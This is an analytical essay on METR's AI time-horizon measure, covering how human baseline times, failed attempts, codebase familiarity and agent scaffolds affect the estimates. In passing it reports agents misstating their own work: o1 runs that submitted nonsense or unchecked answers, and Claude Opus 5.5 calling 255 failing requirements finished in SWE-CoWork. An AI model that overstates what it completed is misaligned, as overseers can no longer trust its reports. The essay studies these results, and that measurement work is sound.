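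If every human time is too long by a factor of *k*, every horizon is too long by the same factor. Suppose METR's contractors were slow, and a better-chosen group would have finished every task *k* times faster. Each log *t* would then fall by log *k*. The agents' successes and failures would not change, so the same probabilities would still fit them best, and the formula gives those probabilities only if log *h* also falls by log *k*.

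The growth rate doesn't change, because all the agents' horizons shrink by the same factor. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). If every horizon were halved, the doubling time would stay the same, but agents would reach any given horizon one doubling time later, or about seven months. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the trend than in any single agent's horizon.

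An error that depends on task length is more troublesome because it stretches or compresses the scale. In a note on the measure's limits, METR argues that even this has little effect on the long-run trend, since task lengths differ by a factor of roughly 10,000. For example, if the longest tasks really take twice as long as recorded, and the error grows evenly from zero at the short end, the true range is a factor of 20,000, and the true doubling time is only about 7% shorter than the measured one.

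### What a human time includes

Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts to learn how baseliners spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, 25% to 75% of the time was spent on reading instructions or working out how to submit the answer, rather than on the problem itself. Even on tasks designed to need little background, baseliners spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things such as how to forward a network port.

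Some of this overhead belongs in the measurement, since the freelancer and the agent both have to read the brief, though the agent reads much faster. But overhead that hardly varies with the difficulty of the task inflates short times far more than long ones. The SWAA times largely exclude it, because they cover only reading the question and choosing an answer. The scale therefore measures different things below and above around one minute, where the tasks change from one suite to the other, and the agents' success rates also jump there. The jump matters little for current agents, whose horizons are measured in hours, but it is one reason to be cautious about the early part of the trend.

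METR averages baseline times with the geometric mean, because the times have a long tail of slow attempts and because this mean predicts the agents' success better than the arithmetic mean does. If one baseliner takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the arithmetic mean is 2.5 hours. Across METR's data, using the arithmetic mean would raise the averages by about 25%. A company estimating its wage bill would want the arithmetic mean, because it pays for the slow attempts in full.

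The choice of people matters at least as much. METR notes that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster than its contractors. It also thinks its times probably overestimate how long professionals would take in their normal jobs, where they know the project. The treatment of failed attempts, by contrast, tends to shorten the measured times.

### Why METR drops failed attempts

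People failed nearly half of their attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and their success rate on the longer tasks was often below 50%. Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for leaving failures out of the human times. Estimating how the chance of success rises with time spent would take many more attempts per task than METR could afford. Many people also failed for reasons that don't apply to agents, such as lacking the expertise for the task or giving up without a clear reason.

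The pay scheme made this worse because METR wanted successful attempts and so rewarded success and speed. A contractor who was stuck could often earn more by guessing quickly or moving to another task. For example, a 20% chance of a $200 bonus after three more hours is worth $40 on average, while an easier task with an 80% chance of a $100 bonus after one hour is worth $80. Giving up is the sensible choice here, so it is weak evidence about whether the contractor could have finished.

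Dropping the failures still makes tasks look shorter than they are, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose two of four people finish a task, after two and three hours, and the other two give up after four. METR's method gives the geometric mean of two and three, about 2.4 hours, even though half the group worked for four hours without finishing.

Statisticians usually handle such data with survival analysis, which treats an unfinished attempt of four hours as evidence that the task takes that person more than four hours. The simplest version assumes that a person who is still working is equally likely to finish in any given minute. The estimated average is then the total time worked divided by the number of successes, which here is 13 hours divided by two, or 6.5 hours. If the two people who gave up had stopped after ten minutes each, the estimate would have been 2.7 hours. An attempt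 abandoned early for a better-paid task therefore adds little to the estimate, which partly answers METR's worry about irrelevant failures. The method assumes that those who quit would have been no slower than those who carried on, so 6.5 hours is too low if they quit because they were struggling.

METR also treats abandoned attempts differently for agents and people. Kwa and colleagues examined 32 failed runs by o1 and classified half of them as premature abandonment, in which the agent submitted nonsense or an unchecked answer partway through. These runs count against the agent. When a contractor abandons a task, METR drops the attempt, so the human time comes only from those who persisted. This is defensible if the aim is to measure how long a task takes a competent person who finishes it, but it means the time horizon is based on all of an agent's attempts and only the successful human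 ones.

### Baseliners as the human standard

Kwa and colleagues also fitted a curve to the baseliners' successes and failures, as they had for the agents, and found a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours. A reader might expect a horizon near eight hours, because METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task. Measured against the 1.5-hour figure, o3 had already overtaken people in 2025, with a horizon of about 110 minutes.

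Kwa and colleagues reject that conclusion. They think the human figure is artificially low because so many failures resulted from the incentives, and they warn against comparing it directly with an agent's horizon. Another difficulty is that the same people supply both the task lengths and the success rates. If three people out of ten finish a task in about 90 minutes, METR records a 90-minute task with a 30% human success rate. An agent that solves it in 40% of runs has done better than the group, yet this result pulls the agent's horizon below 90 minutes.

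A post titled *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes changing the measure for this reason. It argues that a fixed success rate of 50% or 80% has no connection to how reliable people are, so nobody knows which horizon counts as human level. It proposes comparing the agent's success rate with the baseliners' at every task length. The agent would reach human level when it matches or beats them at every length, and until then its horizon would be the length at which the two curves cross. The post also argues that METR's current horizons are too short relative to its average baseliner, because the task times come only from baseliners who succeeded.

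Critics of the proposal object that METR's contractors had weak incentives, so beating them doesn't mean beating properly motivated engineers. The reply, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, accepts that METR needs better baselines. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the crossing point for Claude Opus 4.5 would be only 35.9 minutes, but the projected date for human-level performance would move only from early to late 2026.

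A crossing point can be extremely unstable, for a reason that follows from METR's formula. If people have a horizon *h*ₚ and slope βₚ, and the agent has a horizon *h*ₐ and slope βₐ, the curves cross at the task length *t* for which

log *t* = log *h*ₐ + βₚ(log *h*ₐ − log *h*ₚ) / (βₐ − βₚ)

The formula for the crossing point divides by the difference between the slopes, so a small change in either slope can move the crossing point a long way. Suppose people have a horizon of 1.5 hours and a slope of 0.5, and an agent has a horizon of six hours and a slope of 0.6. The curves cross ten doublings above six hours, at 6,144 hours, or 256 days of continuous work. If the agent's slope is 0.55 instead, they cross twenty doublings above six hours, at about 718 years. A benchmark with a few hundred tasks could not distinguish a slope of 0.6 from one of 0.55, and figures such as 444 billion minutes probably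 arise in this way.

A comparison of success rates on tasks of, say, two to four hours would be far more stable than a crossing point and would still use people as the standard. However, it would show only whether an agent outperforms contractors under METR's pay scheme. METR could learn more from its existing recordings. If reviewers sorted the failed attempts by whether the person was stuck, submitted a wrong answer or left for another task, METR could exclude only the last group from the human success rate. A more direct but expensive test would be to pay a new group by the hour, with a large bonus for success and no other tasks to switch to.

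### Two reanalyses from 2026

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with the failed human attempts included. It also carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final results, whereas METR's fit treats each time as exact, although it may come from a few attempts or an estimate.

Counting the failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, equivalent to between two and a half and four months of progress if horizons double every seven months. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widens the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between baseliners would have by far the largest effect, multiplying or dividing horizons by 2.3. Doubling times, however, change by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

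The formula predicts this for errors that affect tasks of all lengths about equally. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger baseliners, a bias that ErnestScribbler names and that might behave differently. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with those for easy tasks, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. The public data don't show which baseliner attempted which task, so METR would have to release that information to settle this.

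METR's formula implies that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for agents by the same amount. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Typically about four people had attempted each task, and 29% of the tasks had an expert's estimate instead of a measured time.

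They replaced log *t* in the formula with *f*(log *t*), where *f* is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. The data determine its shape, except that it can never fall as tasks get longer. All the models share one *f*, so it converts human time to difficulty for AI in the same way for each model. A second version draws on item-response theory, the statistics that exam designers use to estimate question difficulty and student ability together. It gives each task its own difficulty, which depends partly on human time, partly on the task's family and partly on the task itself.

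The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where the time a task takes people barely predicts how hard it is for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

To check that the curve wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from a fit to the other four. Both of their versions were more accurate than a slightly improved form of METR's method on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for some of these the new horizon falls outside METR's original 95% confidence interval. These are older models, so the correction changes the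 history of the trend more than the standing of current agents.

Overhead in the human times might help to explain the flat stretch, since the flat stretch covers the same task lengths as the 5-to-15-minute recordings in which people spent so much time on instructions. The overhead would have to vary a lot from task to task, because a constant overhead would put tasks of different difficulty in a narrow range of recorded times and make the curve steeper there.

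The reanalysis also confirms that an agent's repeated runs on a task provide less information than independent runs would. All of an agent's runs on a task agree in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Adding tasks therefore improves the estimates more than adding runs does.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plot each model's estimated ability without converting it to time, the points nearly match METR's chart after rescaling. METR's numbers may therefore be a good measure of general ability on these tasks but less accurate as estimates of human time. The spline also cannot show how difficulty changes for tasks longer than 30 hours, the longest in the data. It could rise steeply or level off again.

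### Tasks too long to time

Agents have been outgrowing the task set. In its February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took contractors eight hours or less. An expanded suite, Time Horizon 1.1, released in January, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). This narrowed the uncertainty, with the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 falling from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

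METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. A successful baseline for an eight-hour task takes a skilled contractor a full day, and more than half of the attempts may fail. Human data is therefore scarcest for the long tasks, which matter most for current agents.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, advises against taking the figure literally because there are few very long tasks and their human times are more often guesses. The interval probably understates the uncertainty, because METR calculates it by repeatedly resampling tasks and runs. This shows how much the result depends on the particular tasks in the suite, but not whether experts misjudged the human times for most of the long tasks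 in the same direction.

Technical choices also matter more when an agent fails few of the tasks. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values in a fitted curve. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less, according to METR's (2026) note on modelling assumptions. By May, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

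METR updated the measure in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) and found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same article gives the doubling time on METR's earlier chart as four months. At that rate, horizons grow eightfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month doubling time in the 2025 study.

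Errors in those estimates affect the faster trend more than the original one, because it covers a shorter span of task lengths. Suppose the human time estimates are correct at 10 hours but only half the true time at 100 hours, with the error growing evenly in between. Agents whose measured horizons rise tenfold across that span have actually improved twentyfold, and a measured doubling time of four months should be 3.1. If the estimates at 100 hours are instead twice the true time, the actual improvement is fivefold and the doubling time is 5.7 months. Growth would be faster than the original seven-month trend either way, but a forecast of when agents will manage month-long projects would change considerably. Even a few successful baselines on randomly chosen long tasks would narrow the range of doubling times.

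The November update also includes open-ended tasks that depend on judgment, and agents did worse on them. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Human completion time is a less natural measure of difficulty for such tasks, because a person can spend a week designing an evaluation and still produce a poor one, and there is no target score to mark when the task is finished.

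## How familiarity with the code changes the human baseline

METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task in its suite as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer with little or no context. Someone who already knows a codebase can repair it far more quickly. METR measured the difference in a small experiment on its own code.

### METR's experiment on its own repository

Kwa and colleagues picked five recent issues (bug reports or requested changes) from METR's internal repository for analysing its evaluations. The issues were real work for METR's staff, and their solutions were not in the models' training data. One issue combined two jobs, so there were six tasks. METR recorded the maintainers' times on all six, had outside contractors attempt four, and ran three models from 2024 on every task.

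Maintainers graded the solutions by hand, as if they were reviewing pull requests. A solution scored 0 if it was wrong and needed a fundamental rewrite, 0.25 if it needed minor changes before merging, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, and 1 if they could merge it as it stood. The models' scores below are averages over 5 to 12 runs.

| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | o1 |
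|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, first job | 235 min | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, second job | 5 min | 69 min | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Issue 10 | 20 min | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Maintainers took 35 minutes in total on the four tasks that both groups attempted, while contractors took almost six hours. On individual tasks, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The lowest ratio comes from Issue 8, where the contractor's solution still needed changes after 113 minutes, so the ratio for a finished repair would be higher.

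Four pairs of times from one repository can't support a precise estimate. The geometric mean of the four ratios is about 12, but even if the tasks were a random sample of repairs, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5 to 29. Small timing errors also matter when the maintainer takes only five minutes. The ratio for Issue 1 would be 27 if the maintainer actually took three minutes and 12 if it was seven. In addition, the contractor who did the second repair of Issue 9 worked on a slightly different version of the issue.

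The gap does not come entirely from familiarity either. Samuel Albanie, in an online comment on the METR paper, points out that METR's employees were probably selected for being good at this kind of work. A cleaner experiment would time the same people on their own project and on a similar one they had never seen.

### Why contractor times fit the models better

The models did much worse than one would expect from the maintainers' times. On METR's main task suite, GPT-4o had a 50% time horizon of about 9 minutes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 29 minutes and o1 39 minutes. The time-horizon formula converts these into expected success rates on the four paired tasks, assuming a slope of 0.6 for every model.

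| Model | Expected from maintainers' times | Expected from contractors' times | Actual average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 13% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 76% | 28% | 36% |
| o1 | 80% | 33% | 43% |

The actual scores include partial credit, so they aren't exactly success rates, but for all three models they are much closer to what contractors' times would predict. The mismatch is clearest in issue 11, which asked for simple comments in ten Python files. Maintainers needed less than five minutes, but the models failed in all of about 30 runs.

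When a maintainer finishes a task in five minutes, that figure excludes the time they already spent learning the project. A contractor has to do some of that learning during the task, and so does an agent, which starts each run with no knowledge of the project. Kwa and colleagues conclude that time horizons may correspond better to the labour of a person with little context than to that of an experienced insider.

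Contractors and models struggled for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the tools and techniques in the codebase. They had to find out what DVC was (a program that tracks data files and reruns the steps of an analysis) or remind themselves how bootstrapping works (estimating uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data). The models knew these things but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase.

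The good fit may therefore be partly luck, because two different weaknesses happened to have effects of about the same size. A short tutorial on DVC would probably have made the contractors faster without changing the models' results. Predictions based on the contractors' times would then have overestimated the models' success. For the same reason, a fit found with models from 2024 may not hold for current agents, which are much more capable.

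Familiarity also affected grading. When METR had different people score the same solutions, maintainers' scores correlated at 0.88 to 0.91, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for contractors. This means two maintainers' scores shared about 80% of their variation, while two contractors' scores shared about 30%. Maintainers were also faster, averaging 3.5 minutes per solution compared with 8 for contractors. Hiring outsiders to judge patches may save maintainers' time but produce much noisier scores.

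### Three kinds of familiarity

A developer can be familiar with the codebase, the programming technique, or the particular task and its solution. METR's maintainers had the first two kinds of familiarity and possibly some of the third. Issue 8 consists of one sentence, which identifies the fault as METR's bootstrapping not reweighting runs. Whoever wrote it had already found the fault, and the 20 minutes may not include the time spent finding it.

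A model may know the solution through contamination, because public projects usually keep the issue, the discussion and the merged fix on the open web, where AI developers collect training data. A model trained to predict that text may reproduce part of the fix when a researcher gives it the same issue. It can benefit even if it doesn't remember any line exactly, because knowing which file to change removes much of the search.

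| Who attempts the task | Knows the codebase | Knows the technique | May know the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | Yes | Usually | Yes, after diagnosing the fault |
| Outside contractor | No | Varies | Rarely |
| Model, old issue in a public project | Partly, from training | Usually | Yes, from training |
| Model, new issue in the same project | Partly, from training | Usually | No |
| Model, issue in a private project | No | Usually | No |

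Comparing the last three rows could help separate the effects. If the tasks are equally hard, the fall in a model's score from old to new public issues estimates how much the model gained from having seen the fixes. The further fall on private issues estimates how much it gained from knowing the codebase. Contractors new to both projects could check whether the tasks are equally hard.

Only private code removes both advantages. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a benchmark of ten tasks from production codebases that the company licensed from businesses. Neither the code nor the solutions are on the public internet, and the agents have to work out each business's own rules. The top-ranked agent, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, resolved 38.8%. Comparing that score with a maintainer's would set a very demanding standard, because a maintainer already knows those rules.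 A contractor new to the code would be closer to the agent's position.

### SWE-bench Verified's time estimates

One widely used set of human time estimates is for an engineer who knows the code better than a contractor but less well than a maintainer. The estimates come from SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench filtered to tasks that are well specified and automatically checkable. Annotators estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the codebase. They classified each task as taking under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours.

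Kwa and colleagues had their own contractors attempt six of the tasks. Four were from the group expected to take under 15 minutes, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Their geometric mean is 33 minutes, more than eight times the 3.9 minutes that METR assigns to that group in its calculation. The other two, from the group expected to take one to four hours, each took between two and three hours. They averaged 132 minutes, compared with the 120 that METR assigns.

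The estimates were therefore far too short for developers new to the code on easy tasks, but about right on long ones. This error changes the trend in measured time horizons as well as their level, because weaker models' results depend more on the easy tasks. Between Claude 3 Opus and o1, the measured time horizon grew 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified (from 0.83 to 51 minutes) but only sixfold on METR's own tasks (from 6.4 to 39 minutes). For 2024 models, the doubling times are about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified and 143 days on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues think the short estimates for easy tasks explain at least part of the difference. Contamination could add to it, since the SWE-bench Verified tasks come from public projects.

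SWE-bench Verified now matters less for leading models. In February 2026, OpenAI published a post about why it had stopped using the benchmark to measure them (cited in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, 2026). The human times still matter to anyone using the older results to work out how fast agents improved.

### A fixed cost or a multiple

The SWE-bench times suggest that unfamiliarity with the code adds a roughly fixed amount of time to a task instead of multiplying the time it takes. Developers new to the code needed about half an hour extra on the short tasks and 12 minutes extra on the long ones. In METR's own repository, the contractors took 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer than developers who knew the code, or about 80 minutes on average, although the ratio between the two groups' times varied more than threefold.

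There is little evidence that unfamiliarity with the code adds a fixed amount of time to a job rather than multiplying it. Three of METR's four pairs have the same maintainer time, so only Issue 8 can distinguish the two, and its contractor didn't produce a mergeable solution. The first job of Issue 9 took a maintainer 235 minutes and would have been a much better test, but METR has no contractor time for it. A contractor should need a little over five hours for that job if unfamiliarity adds a fixed 80 minutes, but 47 hours if it slows work twelvefold.

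What a long time horizon means depends heavily on whether unfamiliarity adds a fixed amount of time or multiplies it. Suppose an agent can do tasks that take a contractor eight hours in codebases like METR's. If unfamiliarity adds a fixed 80 minutes, a maintainer would need six hours and 40 minutes for the same tasks. If it multiplies the time by 12, a maintainer would need only 40 minutes. Most tasks in METR's main suite need little context, so the correction there should be smaller.

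### The material that staff absorb when they join

Albanie argues that agents do badly on work that needs a lot of context partly because they don't get the information a new employee gets. A maintainer has absorbed chat threads, emails, in-person conversations, plans, priorities, old issues and the code of the project's dependencies. An agent in a simple scaffold such as METR's usually gets only the repository and the task. Albanie calls this missing information a "context overhang", meaning useful information that exists but hasn't yet been put into the model's context window.

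The argument is that properly onboarding people to a project makes them perhaps ten times faster, judging by METR's internal issues. Models can read much faster than people, so they should gain most of the same benefit, and possibly more, once they receive the same material. Many long and valuable tasks depend on this context, so agents should improve sharply on them when companies connect the agents to their records. A trend measured on self-contained tasks would underestimate this improvement. According to Albanie, companies hadn't connected agents to their records because the records are in formats made for people and sharing them creates security risks.

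The first step is the easiest to question because the tenfold figure comes from four tasks and may not apply to longer ones. METR's time horizons have grown faster since Albanie wrote, but mostly on self-contained tasks, so the faster growth is not evidence for this explanation.

Giving agents access to information also doesn't ensure that they use it. Kwa and colleagues describe a task in which the agents knew that documentation for a programming interface was on the machine, but typically guessed how the interface worked and read the documentation only after an error. Better models may no longer do this.

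A maintainer may never write down some of what they know. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) examines chains of agents in which each one leaves a note for the next. The agents recorded their conclusions but left out observations they couldn't yet interpret, so later agents couldn't combine those observations with their own. The study concerns agents, but a maintainer who has noticed three odd crashes without seeing a pattern would probably leave them out of a guide for newcomers too.

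Researchers could test Albanie's argument by giving contractors and agents tasks in a private codebase. All of them would get the task and the code, and half of each group would also get the same onboarding material, made up of old issues, design documents and chat threads. Maintainers would attempt the same tasks to provide a reference. The onboarding material would have to predate the tasks, or it might contain the answers.

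If both groups moved most of the way towards the maintainers' results, missing information would explain most of the gap. If contractors improved and agents didn't, the agents' problem would be using the material. If neither improved, the maintainers' advantage would have to come from practice, selection or knowledge that the documents leave out. A third group of contractors could take a course on the tools instead, which would separate the effect of knowing the technique from the effect of knowing the codebase.

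Albanie asks for a study that measures onboarding time separately from time on the task. This separation is necessary because onboarding can help a person with many later tasks. A contractor who spends 20 hours reading and then saves 80 minutes on each repair recovers the reading time after 15 repairs. An agent that keeps no memory between tasks has to reread the material every time, though it reads far faster. Kwa and colleagues note that onboarding can last from a few weeks to more than a year, so even 20 hours of reading would reproduce only part of it.

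### SWE-CoWork

A recent benchmark, *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026), comes close to the agents' half of this experiment. It has 101 assignments in 101 real codebases. Agents work in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues, each of whom knows only part of what the agent needs. According to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), the agent gets a briefing of about 200 words, along with a project board, documents, chat histories and old change requests. On average, six colleagues hold requirements that it has to ask for. It has eight hours to find these requirements, resolve contradictions, write and test the code, and leave a handover note.

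GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 passed about 63% of the hidden tests for new behaviour but completed only 8 and 7 of the 101 assignments, respectively, because an assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass. The best of the other nine models completed one. DeepSeek V4 Pro sent its colleagues almost no messages and obtained about 2% of the requirements they held.

The researchers also gave two models all the requirements at the start. GPT-6 Astra then passed nearly 79% of the tests, about 16 percentage points more than before, and Seed Evolving improved by a similar amount. Neither completed any more assignments. This partly supports Albanie. Missing information clearly held the agents back, but supplying it didn't help them finish more assignments. Such an experiment needs a graded score, as *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* recommends, because a count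 of finished assignments alone would have made the information appear useless.

In an average run, 93% of Claude Opus 5.5's first questions about the items it looked into went to the responsible colleague, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up. Of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56% failed in the implementation even though the agent had the requirement. Of the 826 requirements it reported as finished, 255 failed their tests.

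Like the 2024 models in METR's repository, these agents had the technical knowledge but lost track of the wider job. Their tasks were much larger, though. The reference solutions add nearly 3,000 lines of code across 60 files on average, whereas METR's maintainers finished half of their tasks in five minutes. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, also simulates the colleagues, and real colleagues might be more forthcoming or less patient.

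Agents can gather information better when the job isn't a large programming task. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tests agents on simulated days of general office work with a company handbook and 15 colleagues. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days without a prohibited action, but 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. The models and tasks differ too much from SWE-CoWork's to show how much the handbook helped.

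Xuan's abstract reports no human baseline for SWE-CoWork, and Cornelißen's detailed account doesn't mention one either. The low completion rate therefore can't show that agents are worse than new employees. To match the average reference solution in eight hours, a person would need to write more than six lines a minute, even if they spent no time reading or talking to anyone. Most contractors would probably complete no assignments under those conditions, and even a maintainer might complete few. For a more informative human baseline, newcomers and maintainers could work on a sample of the assignments for several weeks, with the number of requirements each had met recorded after eight hours and at the end.

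## Experiments that change the tools

A human baseline depends on the tools people use as well as on who they are. Researchers can measure a tool's effect by changing only the tool and keeping the tasks and the model or person the same, which is easier with agents than with people.

### SWE-agent and the plain shell

Early coding agents typically worked through software made for people, such as the Linux shell. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, argued that language models are a new kind of user and need an interface of their own. The shell has no simple command for changing a few lines in the middle of a file, and it gives no warning when a change breaks the code. Their scaffold, SWE-agent, keeps the shell and adds several features:

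- Three search commands look for file names or text and return at most 50 results. If there are more, the agent gets a message suggesting a narrower search.
- A file viewer shows up to 100 numbered lines at a time, and the agent can scroll or jump to a line.
- An edit command replaces a range of lines and displays the result. A linter, a program that checks code for errors, inspects each edit, and the scaffold discards invalid ones and asks the agent to try again.
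- The scaffold shortens every command's output to a single line once five newer outputs have arrived, which saves space in the context window.

Yang and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on 300 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench. It solved 54 of them (18%) with SWE-agent and 33 (11%) with a plain shell. The model was the same, so apart from chance, the difference comes from the interface and the instructions that came with it.

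Both agents had a demonstration, a worked example in the prompt. Without it, SWE-agent solved 16.3% and the shell agent 7.3%, so the gap widened from 7 points to 9. The 10.7-point lead in the paper's introduction matches a comparison of SWE-agent with a demonstration and the shell agent without one, so 7 or 9 points is the fairer figure.

Yang and colleagues also changed one part of SWE-agent at a time.

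| Version of SWE-agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Complete | 18.0% |
| No demonstration | 16.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Full record of earlier outputs | 15.0% |
| Whole file shown instead of 100 lines | 12.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |

A difference of two or three points is fewer than ten tasks, so chance could explain the smaller effects. One-at-a-time search imitates editors such as Vim and VS Code, where a person steps through the matches and stops at a promising one. GPT-4 Turbo tended to step through every match, which used up its budget or context window, and it did worse than with no search commands at all. A feature that is convenient for people handicapped this agent, so giving both sides the same editor would not have been neutral.

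### Scaffold comparisons with newer models

GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests whether newer models do better in those two products than in METR's usual scaffolds. One of these scaffolds, ReAct, is little more than the basic agent loop. In the other, Triframe, one copy of the model advises on strategy, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated action.

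METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex, then estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping. Claude Code had a longer 50% time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the resampled datasets, and Codex had a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%. Triframe may be slightly better for GPT-5, but neither difference was statistically significant.

METR also checked whether the products had too few tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). Quadrupling Claude Opus 4.5's original budget of 8 million tokens barely changed its time horizon in Claude Code. The run records suggest that the lack of a user is a better explanation. GPT-5 in Codex often ended with a report to a user who didn't exist, for example offering to save its changes to the project's history. People who use Claude Code and Codex mostly check in and correct the agent as it works. An autonomous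 test like METR's removes this part of the products' normal working conditions.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent gain in real-world usefulness came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR misses this gain because it tests models only in its own scaffold. A reply under the same post, written from METR's side, points out that METR has tested both products. That test answers the claim that METR's scaffolds hold models back on its own tasks. But it didn't measure how much the products help a person working with them, which could be a great deal. A difference too small to be statistically significant could also matter to a customer.

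*Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) found larger differences on security tasks. The researchers ran GPT-5 in three coding scaffolds on 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications. The agent had to break into each application and retrieve a secret string. The researchers generated a new string for every run so that memorized answers were useless. Each scaffold went through the whole set twice, with a limit of $0.75 per task.

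| Scaffold | Solved, first pass | Solved, second pass | Solved at least once | Solved both times | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70 | 70 | 81 | 59 | $27.71 |
| OpenCode | 57 | 54 | 67 | 44 | $11.93 |
| Pi | 58 | 46 | 65 | 39 | $12.00 |

Codex's lead over both rivals in the first pass is statistically significant. But Codex led Pi by 12 tasks in that pass, and Pi's own two passes differ by the same number, so a single pass is an unreliable basis for ranking scaffolds.

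All three had the same spending limit, but Codex spent about 2.3 times as much as the others. Running OpenCode twice would cost slightly less than running Codex once and would solve 67 tasks, compared with Codex's 70. Counting the better of two attempts is reasonable here because retrieving the secret string shows that an attempt worked. Most of Codex's advantage may therefore come from doing more work on each task. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* compares combinations of model and scaffold and lists cost and running time per task alongside the scores, so readers can look for such differences.

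These comparisons treat a scaffold as one package, so if one scaffold does better, the cause could be its tools or the way it organizes the work. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* that this confounds research on teams of agents. Researchers who build single agents tend to focus on tools, while those who build teams focus on dividing up the work and often supply simpler tools.

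Zeng and colleagues therefore rebuilt three representative agent designs on one set of tools. The agents had to write entire programs from requirements documents, in tasks based on 50 recent Python projects. A separate agent adapted each original project's tests to the new program. A language model then judged three times whether each requirement was met, and a requirement counted only if all three judgments agreed.

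The best agents met about half of the requirements, and how a design divided the work had a large effect even though the tools were the same. The agents failed mainly by leaving out requirements and not checking their work properly, rather than by writing faulty code. Better editing commands would do little to fix either problem.

### Whether the effect has shrunk

The evidence suggests that strong models need purpose-built commands less than GPT-4 Turbo did. In the 2024 SWE-agent experiment, the more elaborate scaffold solved 64% more tasks than the simple one. The nearest recent counterpart is METR's comparison of ReAct, a very simple loop, with Claude Code, an elaborate product. METR detected no difference between the two with Claude Opus 4.5.

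The security results don't fit a simple story of decline, however. How they compare with 2024 depends on the measure.

| Measure of the gap | SWE-agent over plain shell, 2024 | Codex over OpenCode, first pass, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tasks solved, relative to the weaker scaffold | 64% | 23% |
| Difference in success rate | 7 points | 12.5 points |
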